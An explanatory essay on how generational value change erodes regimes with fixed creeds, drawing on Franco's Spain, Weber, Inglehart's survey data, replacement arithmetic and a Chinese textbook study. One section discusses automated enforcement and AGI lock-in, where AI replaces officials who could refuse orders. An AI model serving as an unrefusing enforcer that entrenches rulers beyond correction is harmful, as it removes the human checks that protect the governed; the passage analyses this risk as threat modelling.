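# Value change between generations under regimes whose goals are fixed

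## How can a regime stand still while its people change?

A fixed-goal regime is a government or governing body that treats a founding creed or set of rules as not open to revision. Several revolutionary and religious states have worked this way, and so does a church that governs its members by a doctrine it holds to be final. The people under such a regime still change, because those who fought for the creed or saw it win die, and the people who replace them inherit it without having had a say. Sociologists and political scientists have long studied what happens next. Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question more recently, because machines may come to do work for which rulers have always needed people.

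Spain under Francisco Franco, the general who won the civil war of 1936–1939 and ruled until his death in November 1975, is an example. On 17 May 1958 Franco promulgated twelve principles of the National Movement, the regime's political organisation. *Los doce principios del Movimiento Nacional*, printed that year, presents them as the ideals behind the "Crusade", the victors' name for the war, and as a digest of laws that the nation had approved by referendum in 1947. Under the principles, Spain was one and indivisible in its destiny, and the nation held it an honour to obey the law of God as the Catholic Church taught it. Franco decreed that the principles were by nature permanent and unalterable. Any law that infringed them was void, and everyone who took public office had to swear to them. In 1966 the regime repeated that they were permanent and unalterable in a new constitutional law,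 which the official gazette printed in full (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 1966).

Some young Spaniards disagreed with the regime even while Franco ruled. Time's *Spain State of Disconformity* summarizes a survey of Spanish students, who thought of themselves as a generation without great teachers. Seventy per cent found the Church's social policy unacceptable, and 65% were convinced that the answer to Spain's problems must be a "socialist-type regime". Students were a small part of the population, and a magazine's summary of one survey is weak evidence of what a whole generation thought. Still, the students who gave these answers did not take the twelve principles as settled.

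The Spaniards who turned 21 in 1976 were born sixteen years after the war ended, and many were grandchildren of men who had fought in it. On 18 November of that year, almost a year after Franco's death, his own parliament, the Cortes, voted for a law that based the state on the sovereign will of the people and called for a new, elected parliament. Contreras's *Victoria de la democracia*, a report filed from Madrid the next day, gives the count as 425 in favour, 59 against and 13 abstentions, where the law needed two thirds. In a referendum that December, 97% of valid votes approved the law on a turnout of 78%, ending the permanent principles after eighteen and a half years.

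The grandchildren did not necessarily bring the creed down. They had no seats in that parliament, and *Transition towards Democracy in Spain*, a Wilson Center paper on public opinion and elite behaviour in those years, describes a reform without any formal breakdown of the old regime. Some of Franco's moderates had argued for reform since the 1960s, while others may have joined it to save their careers. The influence of young people's views on either group is hard to establish, as it would be in any country.

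### Fixed goals and fixed rulers

A regime can keep its rulers and lose its goals. The Chinese Communist Party still governs China, but in the early 2000s it opened its membership to private businesspeople, half a century after a revolution meant to do away with them as a class. Adolfo Suárez was the minister in charge of Franco's National Movement until he became prime minister in the summer of 1976 and steered the Spanish reform through. Goals can also outlast rulers, as the dogmas of the Catholic Church do when the pope changes.

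A ruling party can outlast its creed, so a regime that lasts seventy years by revising what it stands for is not evidence that fixed goals can last that long. A regime's goals are "fixed" if its leaders have ruled out revising them, whether or not the ban holds. Spain's regime counted as a fixed-goal regime in 1958 because its leaders had closed the creed to amendment, even though they failed to keep it closed.

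### Cohorts, legitimacy and the gap

A birth cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years. Carter's entry for *Historical Statistics of the United States* also lists marriage cohorts and school-leaving cohorts, but birth cohorts are the ones that inherit a regime's creed. The demographer Norman Ryder thought a society outlives its members through a kind of metabolism, in which new cohorts arrive every year as old ones die. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, Ryder (1985) described each new cohort as both a possible threat to stability and an opportunity for a society to transform itself. A regime with fixed goals has an interest in preventing that transformation, but it can't stop new cohorts from arriving.

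The new cohorts may or may not supply legitimacy, a word with two senses. In everyday speech, and in much of philosophy, calling a government legitimate is a form of approval, meaning that its power is justified or its commands are binding. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used the word descriptively. His *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* treats legitimacy as a probability that enough people will hold the appropriate attitudes towards a system of authority and act accordingly. In this sense, legitimacy is the belief among the ruled, or among the rulers' own staff, that the regime has a right to rule, and how much of it a government has need not match how just the government is. Philosophers who use the word normatively often separate it from justice too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that institutions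 may be legitimate and still unjust. Weber's sense is the useful one for asking whether a regime will last, because a belief can affect what people do whether or not it is correct.

Obedience and the absence of protest are poor measures of that belief. Weber warned that people may fake loyalty for advantage, or submit because they are weak and see no acceptable alternative.

The legitimacy gap is the distance between what a regime's creed demands and what the people under it think right. The nearest thing in the literature is an idea of the political theorist David Beetham, who objected that Weber had reduced legitimacy to a report of what people believe about their rulers. For Beetham the question was whether people's own beliefs could justify the power over them. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a guide to these theories, sets out the three levels he distinguished and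 the way in which power can fail at each:

| What legitimate power requires | What its absence amounts to |
|---|---|
| Conformity to established rules | Illegitimacy: the rulers break the rules |
| Rules that shared beliefs can justify | Legitimacy deficit: rules and beliefs diverge |
| Expressed consent | De-legitimation: people withdraw consent |

The officials of a regime with fixed goals may apply its founding rules to the letter, and the gap between those rules and what people believe can still widen every year, because the generations whose beliefs supported the rules are dying out. Nearly all the change comes from the people. An ordinary government narrows the gap by amending its laws, but one that has ruled out amendment can only wait, persuade or compel.

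People's values can move away from a regime's goals without the regime losing legitimacy. Someone may think a dress rule foolish and still accept that the government had the right to make it, as most drivers do with some speed limit. How much people can disagree with the rules before they stop believing in the rulers is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between parking rules and religious ones.

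### Four channels from society to regime

Changes in society can reach a regime through its clerks, judges, police officers and soldiers, even if they never reach its creed or its leader. Weber observed that ruling a considerable number of people normally requires a staff who can be relied on to carry out orders. Habit, personal loyalty, pay and ideals tie the staff to the ruler, but he judged that even together these are too weak a foundation, and that the staff normally must also believe in the ruler's right to command.

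Weber made an exception for rulers who share an obvious interest with their guards and whose subjects are helpless. Such a ruler may drop even the pretence of legitimacy toward his subjects, but he still needs some basis for his guards' obedience. Changed values can therefore do the most damage among the regime's staff, and they can affect the regime through the staff, or through the leadership above it, in four ways.

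As officials retire, the regime has to hire their successors from younger cohorts. A Spanish clerk who took office at 25 in 1975 was born eleven years after the Civil War ended, but swore to the same principles as the veteran he replaced. If careers last forty years and people leave at a steady rate, a quarter of the staff is new after a decade and all of it after four. New views reach the top last because senior posts tend to go to those who have served longest. A regime can also slow the change by screening applicants, although an oath mostly excludes only those who refuse to take it.

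**Discretion.** Officials may stop applying a rule while it stays on the books. In eighteenth-century England, juries sometimes valued stolen goods at 39 shillings because theft of 40 shillings' worth from a house carried the death penalty. Jurors are not officials, but they held an official's power when they gave a verdict. Such discretion has no place in Weber's model of administration, which *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser 2021) describes as rule-bound, impersonal and disciplined. Weber's definition of obedience also leaves out the official's own opinion of the order. But his model was an ideal type, a deliberately pure version to compare with real offices, where some people let violations pass. Discretion is the least visible of the four channels, since the law stays the same and nobody has to announce a change.

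**Refusal** occurs when officials openly decline an order. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment who had fired on a crowd one day refused to go out against it the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In the eighteenth century, the Scottish philosopher David Hume had explained why refusal is so dangerous to a ruler. He reasoned in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so those who govern have only opinion to support them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his mamelukes, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion". Refusal doesn't require a change of generation, and the Petrograd soldiers were concerned about a lost war and a hungry city, but new generations matter to this channel because they supply the soldiers.

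A regime's goals can change when its leaders amend or abandon the creed themselves, as the Cortes did in 1976. Death often opens the way, because a successor may want something different from what the founder wanted. How much regimes change through succession is disputed. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), an analysis of how stable future institutions could become, cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It contrasts this with a calculation by the researcher Anders Sandberg, then unpublished, that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims do not directly conflict, because Caplan was concerned with what successors do to a creed and Sandberg with how long individual rulers last.

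Regimes also change in ways that involve none of the four channels. Foreign conquest is one, and Finnveden and colleagues count invasion among the main causes of past instability. A popular uprising is a mixed case, because its success usually depends on whether soldiers refuse orders.

### When machines enforce the rules

Automated enforcement uses machines to detect or punish rule-breaking. It ranges from today's camera systems to AI that could replace human officials. To enforce any rule, someone has to notice the breach, identify the person, judge whether the rule covers the case, decide on a penalty and carry it out.

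Machines that detect notice a breach and identify who committed it. For example, a roadside camera may read number plates and send a list to a police station, where an officer still opens the file and may close it because the driver was rushing to a hospital. Machines that decide and punish take over the remaining steps. If software linked to the same camera issues the fine, takes the money from the driver's account and suspends the licence, no official reviews the case before the penalty. Many real systems fall in between, for instance where an officer nominally approves each penalty but clicks through hundreds in an hour.

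The distinction matters because each of the four channels depends on a person. If machines only detect breaches, officials still hold every position where they could look away or refuse, although an official who ignores a breach may now leave a record of doing so. If machines also decide and punish, they replace some of those officials. Programmers, technicians and commanders remain, and the regime has to recruit them from the younger cohorts like everyone else. The leaders also remain, with whatever power they have to revise the creed.

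The extreme case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that rulers, like everyone else, could delegate tasks only to humans, whose goals often differ from those of the person giving the orders, and that AGI would end this dependence. They are concerned about lock-in, a state in which some feature of society has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. The post *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in as lasting centuries, millennia or longer, though its author admits the definition is a bit vague, while Finnveden and colleagues consider institutions that could keep their goals for millions of years. For a fixed-goal regime of any length, the question is how many of the four channels would survive automated enforcement, and whether those would be enough to change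 its creed.

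## How do values change from one generation to the next, and how fast?

New recruits can bring new values into a government only if the young differ from the old and keep those differences as they age. Many people disagree with their grandparents at twenty but agree with them by sixty. The longest run of survey evidence on the question comes from six West European democracies. None of them had a fixed-goal regime in the survey years, which is a drawback, but people could tell interviewers what they thought without much fear.

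### Growing up poor, growing up secure

In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who later founded the World Values Survey, suggested in *The Silent Revolution in Europe* that the priorities of whole generations in rich countries might be changing. His *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008) restates the theory after decades of surveys and bases it on two hypotheses.

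According to the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to what they lack. Nearly everyone would like freedom, but people who are hungry or afraid put food and safety first, and they give much weight to belonging, esteem or self-expression only after reaching some prosperity. According to the socialisation hypothesis, people's basic values settle before adulthood and change fairly little afterwards.

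The second hypothesis, that values settle early, explains most of the difference between generations. A German born in 1905 turned nine in the first year of the First World War and eighteen in the year of the great inflation. A German born in 1950 grew up with rising wages and a welfare state. In 1970 they lived in the same prosperous country, so they would have had much the same priorities if those depended only on present scarcity. If values settle early, the older one goes on worrying about prices and order for life. The theory therefore predicts a delay between the start of an era of prosperity and the first prosperous cohort's arrival in the electorate, which Inglehart put at fifteen or twenty years. After that, the new values spread only as fast as older cohorts die.

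In the theory, values depend on how secure people feel, so a welfare state or a civil war can matter as much as wages. The theory does not predict that the young will always differ from the old. In low-income societies that had seen little growth for five decades, Inglehart found that young and old were about equally likely to hold traditional values. If the theory is right, a regime that kept its young people as poor as their grandparents might never face a generational gap in values, while one that delivered on its economic promises would create one. Inglehart (2007) granted that parents also hand down values, but argued that first-hand experience can work against those values where the two conflict. Whether a regime's schools and propaganda can outweigh that experience is a separate question.

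### Four goals, choose two

In Inglehart's measure, as Tormos (2012) describes it in *Postmaterialist Values and Adult Political Learning*, interviewers ask people to pick their country's two top goals from four: keeping order in the nation, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices, and protecting free speech. People who pick order and prices count as materialists, those who pick a say in decisions and free speech count as postmaterialists, and those who pick one goal from each pair count as "mixed".

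Most people, or nearly most, are mixed. In Britain in 1999, 23% of respondents were materialists, 14% were postmaterialists and 63% were in between. Researchers usually subtract the percentage of materialists from the percentage of postmaterialists, which gives a score between −100 and +100. Britain's score that year was about −9. The question makes people weigh order against having a say, a choice that many fixed-goal regimes have already made for their subjects. It doesn't mention a creed, so the answers don't directly show whether people would support one.

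In 1970, surveys in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands found that materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over, while postmaterialists were slightly ahead among those under 25. Inglehart reasoned that if each cohort kept its values, materialists and postmaterialists would be about equal in number after four decades, once the older cohorts had died.

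The forecast was roughly right. In the six countries combined, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists four to one in the early 1970s, but by 2006 postmaterialists were slightly ahead. In the United States, the ratio went from three to one in favour of materialists to two to one in favour of postmaterialists. Few forecasts in social science hold up for 35 years, and this one deserves credit, but correctly forecasting the overall shift doesn't prove that the forecaster had the right mechanism.

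The process also slowed. The cohort born between 1956 and 1965 was more postmaterialist than the one before it, but the two cohorts after that, born between 1966 and 1985, were not. By 2006 they seemed to be slightly less so, though all four post-war cohorts stood at about +5. Inglehart blamed rising income inequality, real incomes that had barely grown for most people, cuts to the welfare state, and a lack of work for many young people. The gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts had shrunk to less than half its 1970 size. He expected replacement to keep moving values in the same direction for about two more decades, until around 2026, as the last pre-war cohorts died, and then to stop unless life became more secure again.

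Values keep changing from one generation to the next only as long as each cohort grows up in different conditions from the one before, so generational change is a less reliable threat to a fixed creed than it first appears.

### Why one survey cannot show a generation changing

A single survey can't show whether the young Europeans who gave postmaterialist answers in 1970 did so because of the years in which they grew up or because they were young. If the answers came from the years in which they grew up, they would keep them, and society would change as they replaced their elders. This is a cohort effect. If the answers came from being young, they would become as materialist as their grandparents by 65, and society as a whole would not change. This is a life-cycle effect, which comes with growing older whatever the year of birth. There may also be a period effect, which moves all ages at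 once, as a war or a recession can. One survey can't detect that either, because everyone answers in the same year.

Repeated surveys make it possible to follow a cohort through time, although the people interviewed differ from one survey to the next. These are the net scores for five cohorts in the six countries, as Tormos reports them:

| Born | 1970 | 1980 | 1989 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
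| 1916–1925 | −31 | −41 | −21 | −38 |
| 1926–1935 | −28 | −41 | −14 | −31 |
| 1936–1945 | −19 | −38 | −7 | −13 |
| 1946–1954 | +4 | −28 | +3 | −12 |
| 1955–1964 | too young | −15 | +8 | −8 |

In each of these years the younger cohorts were more postmaterialist than the older ones, apart from a tie in 1980, as a cohort effect would predict. But the scores of all the cohorts also moved together. They fell in the 1970s, when prices were rising fast, recovered by 1989 and then slipped again. The cohort born after the war dropped 32 points between 1970 and 1980, as its members took jobs and had children, but by 1989 it was back where it had started. With only the 1970 and 1980 surveys, that drop could easily have been mistaken for an effect of age. Inglehart likewise found no sign of a life-cycle effect in his own series, which ran to 2006 and in which most cohorts ended slightly more postmaterialist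 than they began.

Cohort analysis cannot answer the question conclusively on its own, although he called it the only conclusive way to do so. A person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these determine the third. Suppose that growing older makes people more materialist by one point a year, while changing times make everybody less materialist by one point a year. Each cohort's line would be flat, as if neither effect existed. No number of surveys can distinguish the two cases without an outside assumption.

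The political scientist Phillips Shively made this objection in 1991 and added that believing in generational effects was therefore as much a matter of faith as believing in ageing. Inglehart and his frequent co-author Paul Abramson accepted the logic but replied in 1995 that the explanations were still not equally plausible, because anyone who preferred the ageing explanation had to name the force that kept cancelling out the effect of ageing. Supporters of that explanation do seem to carry this burden, but rising prosperity is an obvious candidate, since it could move everyone steadily in one direction over decades.

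### The arithmetic of replacement

A small model gives a rough idea of how fast a population's average values can change as older people die and younger people replace them. Suppose adults stay in the population for 60 years, all cohorts are the same size, and nobody changes their mind. When the regime is founded, 80% of adults of every age support its creed. In each cohort that comes of age afterwards, only 30% do.

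Every year one-sixtieth of the adults leave, taking 80% support with them, and one-sixtieth enter with 30%. Average support falls by (80 − 30) ÷ 60, or about 0.83 points a year. After *t* years, for up to 60 years:

support = 80 − (50 ÷ 60) × *t*

It reaches half after 36 years. After 60 years the founding population has gone entirely, and support stays at 30%.

Now suppose that every cohort also loses half a point a year, the founders from the first day and everybody else from the year they come of age. The formula becomes:

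support = 80 − (4 ÷ 3) × *t* + *t*² ÷ 240

The last term is a small correction, since the people who die are replaced by people with no accumulated losses. Support now reaches half after about 24 years, a third sooner than before, though hardly anyone would notice a loss of half a point from one year to the next.

Other assumptions slow the process. New cohorts may come to support the creed more as they age, a life-cycle effect. Or the first cohort to come of age may be almost as loyal as the founders who raised it, and each later cohort slightly less loyal. The table compares the four cases.

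| Assumption | Support after 20 years | Years until support falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| New cohorts enter at 30% and nobody changes | 63% | 36 |
| New cohorts enter at 30% and everyone loses half a point a year | 55% | 24 |
| New cohorts enter at 30% and gain half a point a year as they age, while founders stay at 80% | 65% | 47 |
| Support among new cohorts slides from 80% to 30% over 60 years and nobody changes | 77% | 66 |

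The gradual slide is probably the most realistic of these cases, because support seldom drops as sharply as from 80% to 30% between generations. It is also the hardest to detect early. After 20 years, support has fallen to 63% among people just coming of age but is still 77% in the population as a whole, so a ruler who looked only at the average would conclude that support for the creed was holding up.

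The model's turnover is about right for Western Europe. It replaces 37% of adults over 22 years, and Abramson and Inglehart calculated that 40% of adults in the six countries were replaced between 1970 and 1992. Turnover would be faster in countries where the young cohorts are larger than the old.

Values that many religious creeds address more directly have changed at a similar speed. According to Inglehart, the share of people in France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands who thought homosexuality was never justifiable fell from 44% in 1981 to 21% in 2006. In 1981, 75% of those over 65 held this view, compared with 34% of those aged 18 to 24.

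The model replaces about 42% of adults in 25 years. If everyone who died had thought like the over-65s of 1981 and every newcomer like that year's youngest adults, replacement would have lowered the figure by about 17 points. The actual fall was 23. This estimate is very rough. It may be too high because some of those who died by 2006 were only in their fifties in 1981 and were probably less strict than the over-65s, or too low because later newcomers were probably more accepting than the youngest adults of 1981. Still, replacement could plausibly explain most of the fall, and adults changing their minds could explain the rest. Inglehart also said that replacement was clearly not the only factor.

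### Do adults change their minds?

The size of that remainder has been in dispute for decades. Abramson and Inglehart measured it by imagining a population in which nobody died or came of age after 1970. They used each cohort's actual scores in later years but kept its 1970 weight, so any change in the average had to come from people changing their answers. Between 1970 and 1992 the actual average rose by 19 points. With the 1970 weights it would have risen by two, so they attributed about nine-tenths of the shift to generational replacement.

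Tormos repeated the exercise up to 1999 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He ran four versions of the frozen population, three of which drop a cohort once it becomes too small to measure well, and fitted a straight line to each series. Between 1970 and 1999, the line for the real population rose by 26.8 points and the lines for the frozen populations rose by 16.9 to 20.5 points. By this measure, adults who changed their views account for 63% to 76% of the rise. For 1970 to 1984 he found, as Abramson and Inglehart had, no upward trend without replacement. But high inflation and economic crisis would have held adults' scores down in those years, and from the early 1980s every cohort's score tended to climb. Tormos argues that lasting prosperity changed people's values at all ages.

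But his percentages depend heavily on the straight lines. The actual score rose by only 15.3 points, from −27.6 to −12.3, because values slipped back in the 1990s, which a straight line largely ignores. His table of cohort scores allows a cruder check that compares single years. With the 1970 population held fixed, the score rises by about 4 points between 1970 and 1999, a quarter of the real increase. Between 1970 and 1989 it rises by about 12 points out of 24, or half. The share due to adult change runs from a tenth to three-quarters, depending on the method and the start and end years. The safest reading is that both processes contributed, and that nobody has established how much each did.

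In 1999 the cohorts born between 1946 and 1974 scored between −12 and −5 in Tormos's data, but in 2006 Inglehart put the post-war cohorts at about +5. For his last two data points, Inglehart had switched from the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll, to the World Values Survey. Either the change of survey produced part of the difference, or large numbers of adults changed their answers in seven years. Neither fits well with the view that generational replacement explains nearly all of the change in values.

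Adults' values seem to have changed in Japan too. In 1973 the political scientist Nobutaka Ike responded to Inglehart with Japanese surveys that asked people whether they would leave everything to political leaders. Between 1953 and 1968, agreement fell from 52% to 39% among people born around 1901, and from 30% to 26% among those born around 1931. The older group was still more deferential, but it had changed more, in its fifties and sixties, than the younger group had.

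All of these comparisons follow cohorts, with different individuals in each survey. Panel studies interview the same people repeatedly, so they can better show whether individuals change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models. In one, people update their views when they meet new information. In the other, their dispositions settle early, and their later answers vary around a fixed point. If people update, a new answer should last, and their most recent interview should best predict the next one. If their dispositions are settled, a new answer is a temporary variation, and an older interview should predict the next one just as well.

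Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the 2006 to 2014 panels of the American General Social Survey. The results were complex but fitted settled dispositions somewhat better than updating. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey used a different statistical method and gave stronger support to settled dispositions.

The General Social Survey panels followed each person for only about four years, which is a short time to detect slow change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panel studies and found that people do change persistently as they move through life. These lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and there was also considerable fluctuation from year to year. Changes were more varied among younger cohorts, so adults need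 not all change in the same direction.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A panel study mostly measures whether people keep their place relative to one another, which they can do even as the whole population drifts. In the arithmetic above, a loss of half a point a year means that two people in a hundred stop supporting the creed over four years. A panel could easily miss that loss among ordinary variation, but it would still make support fall to half twelve years sooner.

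For a fixed-goal regime, value change among adults is harder to guard against than generational replacement, because screening recruits doesn't catch officials who took the oath decades ago and have changed their minds since. But adult change can also reverse, as it did in Western Europe when inflation returned in the 1970s, so a regime may regain in a crisis some of the support it lost in good years.

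### Quarrels over the four-item question

Scott Flanagan, who worked mainly with Japanese surveys, argued from 1979 onwards that Inglehart's measure mixes how much people care about money with whether they prefer authority or liberty. Inglehart answered that the original four items behaved the same way in Japan as in the West, and that the overlap with attitudes to authority was peculiar to Japan. The distinction matters more here than in their debate, because a population could stay anxious about prices and still stop wanting to obey. Three of the four items touch on authority or liberty, but the score doesn't separate those preferences from concern about money.

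Jan van Deth asked whether the answers were stable enough to count as values. He followed 569 Dutch people from 1974 to 1979, and most of those who began as materialists or postmaterialists were "mixed" by the end, which seemed to count against the theory. A third interview in 1985 allowed him to separate chance variation from real change, and he concluded that the underlying dimension was remarkably stable.

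Harold Clarke and his colleagues raised the most damaging objection, that the question offers "fighting rising prices" but has no item about unemployment. In the 1980s inflation fell while unemployment rose, and people who worried about jobs had no materialist item to choose for that concern. Clarke and Nitish Dutt argued in 1991 that these people picked "more say" instead and so were counted as postmaterialists. If so, part of the silent revolution would be an artefact of changing economic conditions.

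Inglehart and Abramson replied with statistical models in which inflation lowered postmaterialism and unemployment did not raise it. Germany offers a simpler test. In the spring of 1997 official unemployment was 19% in the east and 8.4% in the west. If unemployment led people to give postmaterialist answers, the east should have had more postmaterialists. But in Clarke's own surveys of 1996 and 1997, 9% of easterners were postmaterialists, compared with 16% of westerners. The two regions differed in other ways too, since East Germans had lived under a communist government for forty years. Even so, the result counts against the simple version of Clarke's claim.

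His group's experiments were more successful. When they replaced the item on prices with one on creating jobs, the number of postmaterialists in a Canadian sample went down. The measured level of postmaterialism in any given year therefore depends partly on the wording, and a swing of a few points is weak evidence of a change in values. The differences between cohorts are harder to explain this way, because old and young answered the same question in the same economy. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor proposed another explanation for those differences, that younger cohorts had more schooling.

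### Outside the rich West

According to the theory, people anywhere who grow up secure will give more weight to freedom and self-expression. In the 2008 article, Inglehart expected this of China and India too, if their growth continued on the same path long enough for a generation to take survival for granted. At the time, Pakistan had 55 materialists for every postmaterialist and Russia had 28, while in Sweden postmaterialists outnumbered materialists five to one.

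Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested whether countries had been growing more alike. They measured how far apart countries' average answers to 40 World Values Survey questions were at each point in time. The answers had moved further apart on 27 of the questions but not on the other 13, and the median correlation between time and distance was a modest 0.28.

The biggest changes concerned personal freedom and obedience. According to *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on the paper, the data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Countries in Europe, the Americas and Oceania moved steadily towards individual freedom, while answers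 in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Growing wealth accompanied this shift in the West, but not in most other countries.

This counts against the scarcity hypothesis, since several Asian countries became rich over those forty years. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a national average can stay flat while a gap opens between young and old, as in the slow decline calculated above. Inglehart also expected values to lag behind wealth by decades, and people in some of the countries may have given interviewers the approved answer. Even so, the speed of change in Western Europe is a poor guide to how fast a creed will lose its followers in Asia or Africa, where the values that changed most in the West have barely changed.

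The World Values Survey has run since 1981 in more than 120 countries, and its newest round may help with some of this, though little of the data is public yet. The Center for Political Studies at the University of Michigan, which runs the American part, says the eighth wave began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026. diaNEOsis, a Greek research organisation, has published results from the survey in Greece in 2025, which show more interest in politics than in the previous wave. As of May 2026, the World Values Survey's news list included webinars and a call for investigators but no release of the new international data.

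Most of the European fieldwork is happening this year. The World Values Survey agreed in 2023 to collect its European data jointly with the European Values Study (2023), a separate programme with a similar questionnaire. According to the latter's *Survey 2026* page, the first country began interviewing in December 2025. The Policy Institute at King's College London has a £1 million grant to run the British part in 2026. In the Netherlands, Mark Boukes's team has added a panel that interviews the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026, according to its project page, *World Value Survey*. Fourteen years is long enough to detect slow changes that shorter panels tend to miss, and those interviews fall at about the time when Inglehart expected generational replacement to stop changing values in Western Europe.

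## Can a regime teach the next generation to believe?

In the calculations above, each new cohort's views came from the period it grew up in. A regime with a creed tries to shape those views itself. It runs the schools, and often the youth movement and television, so it has a decade or more to influence each child. But parents and neighbours may teach children something else.

### Parents, neighbours and teachers

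Economists have a simple model of this contest, adapted from biology and anthropology. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, set out the basic version, in which every parent has one child and everyone either holds a view or does not. Believing parents pass their view on directly with probability *a*, and dissenting parents with probability *b*. A child whose parents fail to convince it copies an adult picked at random from the parents' generation. If *q* is the share of people who believe, then over one generation

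change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose half the adults believe (*q* = 0.5), believing parents convince 40% of their children (*a* = 0.4), and dissenting parents convince 60% (*b* = 0.6). Among 100 children, 50 have believing parents. Of these, 20 adopt their parents' belief, and 15 of the other 30 copy a believer outside the family. Of the 50 children with dissenting parents, 20 look outside the family, and 10 of those copy a believer. That makes 45 believers, so support falls from 50% to 45%. After four generations it is about 31%.

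The term *q*(1 − *q*) makes change slow when nearly everyone agrees, because a child who copies a stranger will usually copy someone who shares the parents' beliefs. With the same family rates and 95% support, support for the creed would fall by less than one percentage point in the first generation.

While the two rates stay fixed, the view with the higher rate eventually takes over the whole population, however small its advantage. Bisin and Verdier's own contribution was to let parents choose how hard to try. Parents who hold a minority view can't rely on the neighbours to pass it on, so they put in more effort, while parents in the majority relax. The population then settles at a mixture:

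long-run *q* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

In this model, *A* is how much believing parents would mind having a dissenting child, and *B* is how much dissenting parents would mind having a believing child. If *A* is 0.6 and *B* is 0.9, 40% of the population ends up holding the creed. Under these assumptions, a regime would find the last dissenting families the hardest to win over, and a creed in decline would keep a devoted minority. The result depends on parents trying harder to pass on their view when it is rare. If they tried harder when it was common, the population would move towards uniformity instead.

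How hard parents try to pass on their view also depends on how common they think it is. In a variant by Della Lena and Panebianco, which Bisin and Verdier review, a minority that overestimates its size makes too little effort and can disappear. By the same logic, dissenters who underestimate their numbers will try harder. People who hide their opinions from one another probably underestimate how many others agree with them, so a regime that enforces silence in public may encourage some parents to talk more at home.

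State schooling can enter the model in two ways. A regime can raise *A* by making believing parents care more about passing on the creed, for example by paying for festivals and clubs that only believers enjoy. In the example above, raising *A* from 0.6 to 0.9 would lift the creed's long-run share from 40% to 50%, but the share would drift back once the money stopped. Or the state can replace the neighbour, as in the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho's version of the model, where an institution such as the education system teaches one mainstream view in place of the randomly chosen adult.

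A mixture of neighbours and schools is more realistic. Suppose some of the children whose parents fail to convince them adopt the school's view, while the others copy a random adult as before. With the same family rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the model gives these outcomes:

| Share of unconvinced children who adopt the school's view | Believers in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 50% |
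| 30% | 86% |
| One third or more | 100% |

These figures are not forecasts, since the long run here can mean dozens of generations. But they show how little a school has to achieve. At 20%, support stays at half even though dissenting families are better at passing on their views. In the worked example, 55 of the 100 children would grow up as dissenters without the school and 50 would with it, so the school has to win over only five of those 55, or about 9%.

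### New textbooks in China

A textbook reform in China gave researchers a rare chance to estimate that percentage. Between 2004 and 2010, every province except Shanghai introduced new high-school textbooks, in different years and only for students just starting high school. Students in the same province who had started a year earlier kept the old books throughout high school. The politics textbook had an openly ideological purpose, and one of its writers called it "the spiritual material that the country provides for its students".

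In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. They compared students who had used the old textbooks with those who had used the new ones, allowing for fixed differences between provinces and between year groups. About 94% of the students identified the cover of the textbook expected for their province and year, so the reform had reached classrooms.

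Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets, in line with the textbooks' aims. These attitudes shifted modestly, by about 10% to 20% of a standard deviation. The researchers also calculated a persuasion rate for each question, the share of students without the desired view who adopted it because of the new books. The median was 8%, close to the 9% the school needs in the example above. More than a quarter of the rates were over 20%.

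The match is partly luck. The old textbooks came from the same government, so the comparison measures only the effect of a better book, and the whole system of schooling may have a larger effect. The attitudes were also narrower than belief in a creed. The government was less successful where it aimed at something deeper. Students' sense of national identity did not change significantly, and their views on the environment moved, if anything, away from what officials wanted.

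Students may have learned which answers were safe, but Cantoni and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. Answers were spread across the scale, and 65% of students rated their trust in local government at three out of five or lower. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not rise, so the textbooks had not just made students more agreeable.

The sample is a bigger problem, because only 18.6% of the students invited online took part. Of the students who had ignored that survey and were asked to take a follow-up on paper, 347 (78%) did so, and the effects were in the same direction in eight of twelve categories. Peking University's students are also unusual. They learned their textbooks better than most, which could make the effects larger than elsewhere, but they are reputed to be liberal, which could make them harder to persuade.

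Students with the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but their political activity hardly differed. The researchers used a separate survey of Chinese adults to estimate that the added trust might make people 15% to 20% less likely to join protests or refuse taxes. That estimate assumes that trust causes the difference in behaviour, which a correlation can't establish. All the students had left school no more than four years earlier, so the study can't show whether the effects last.

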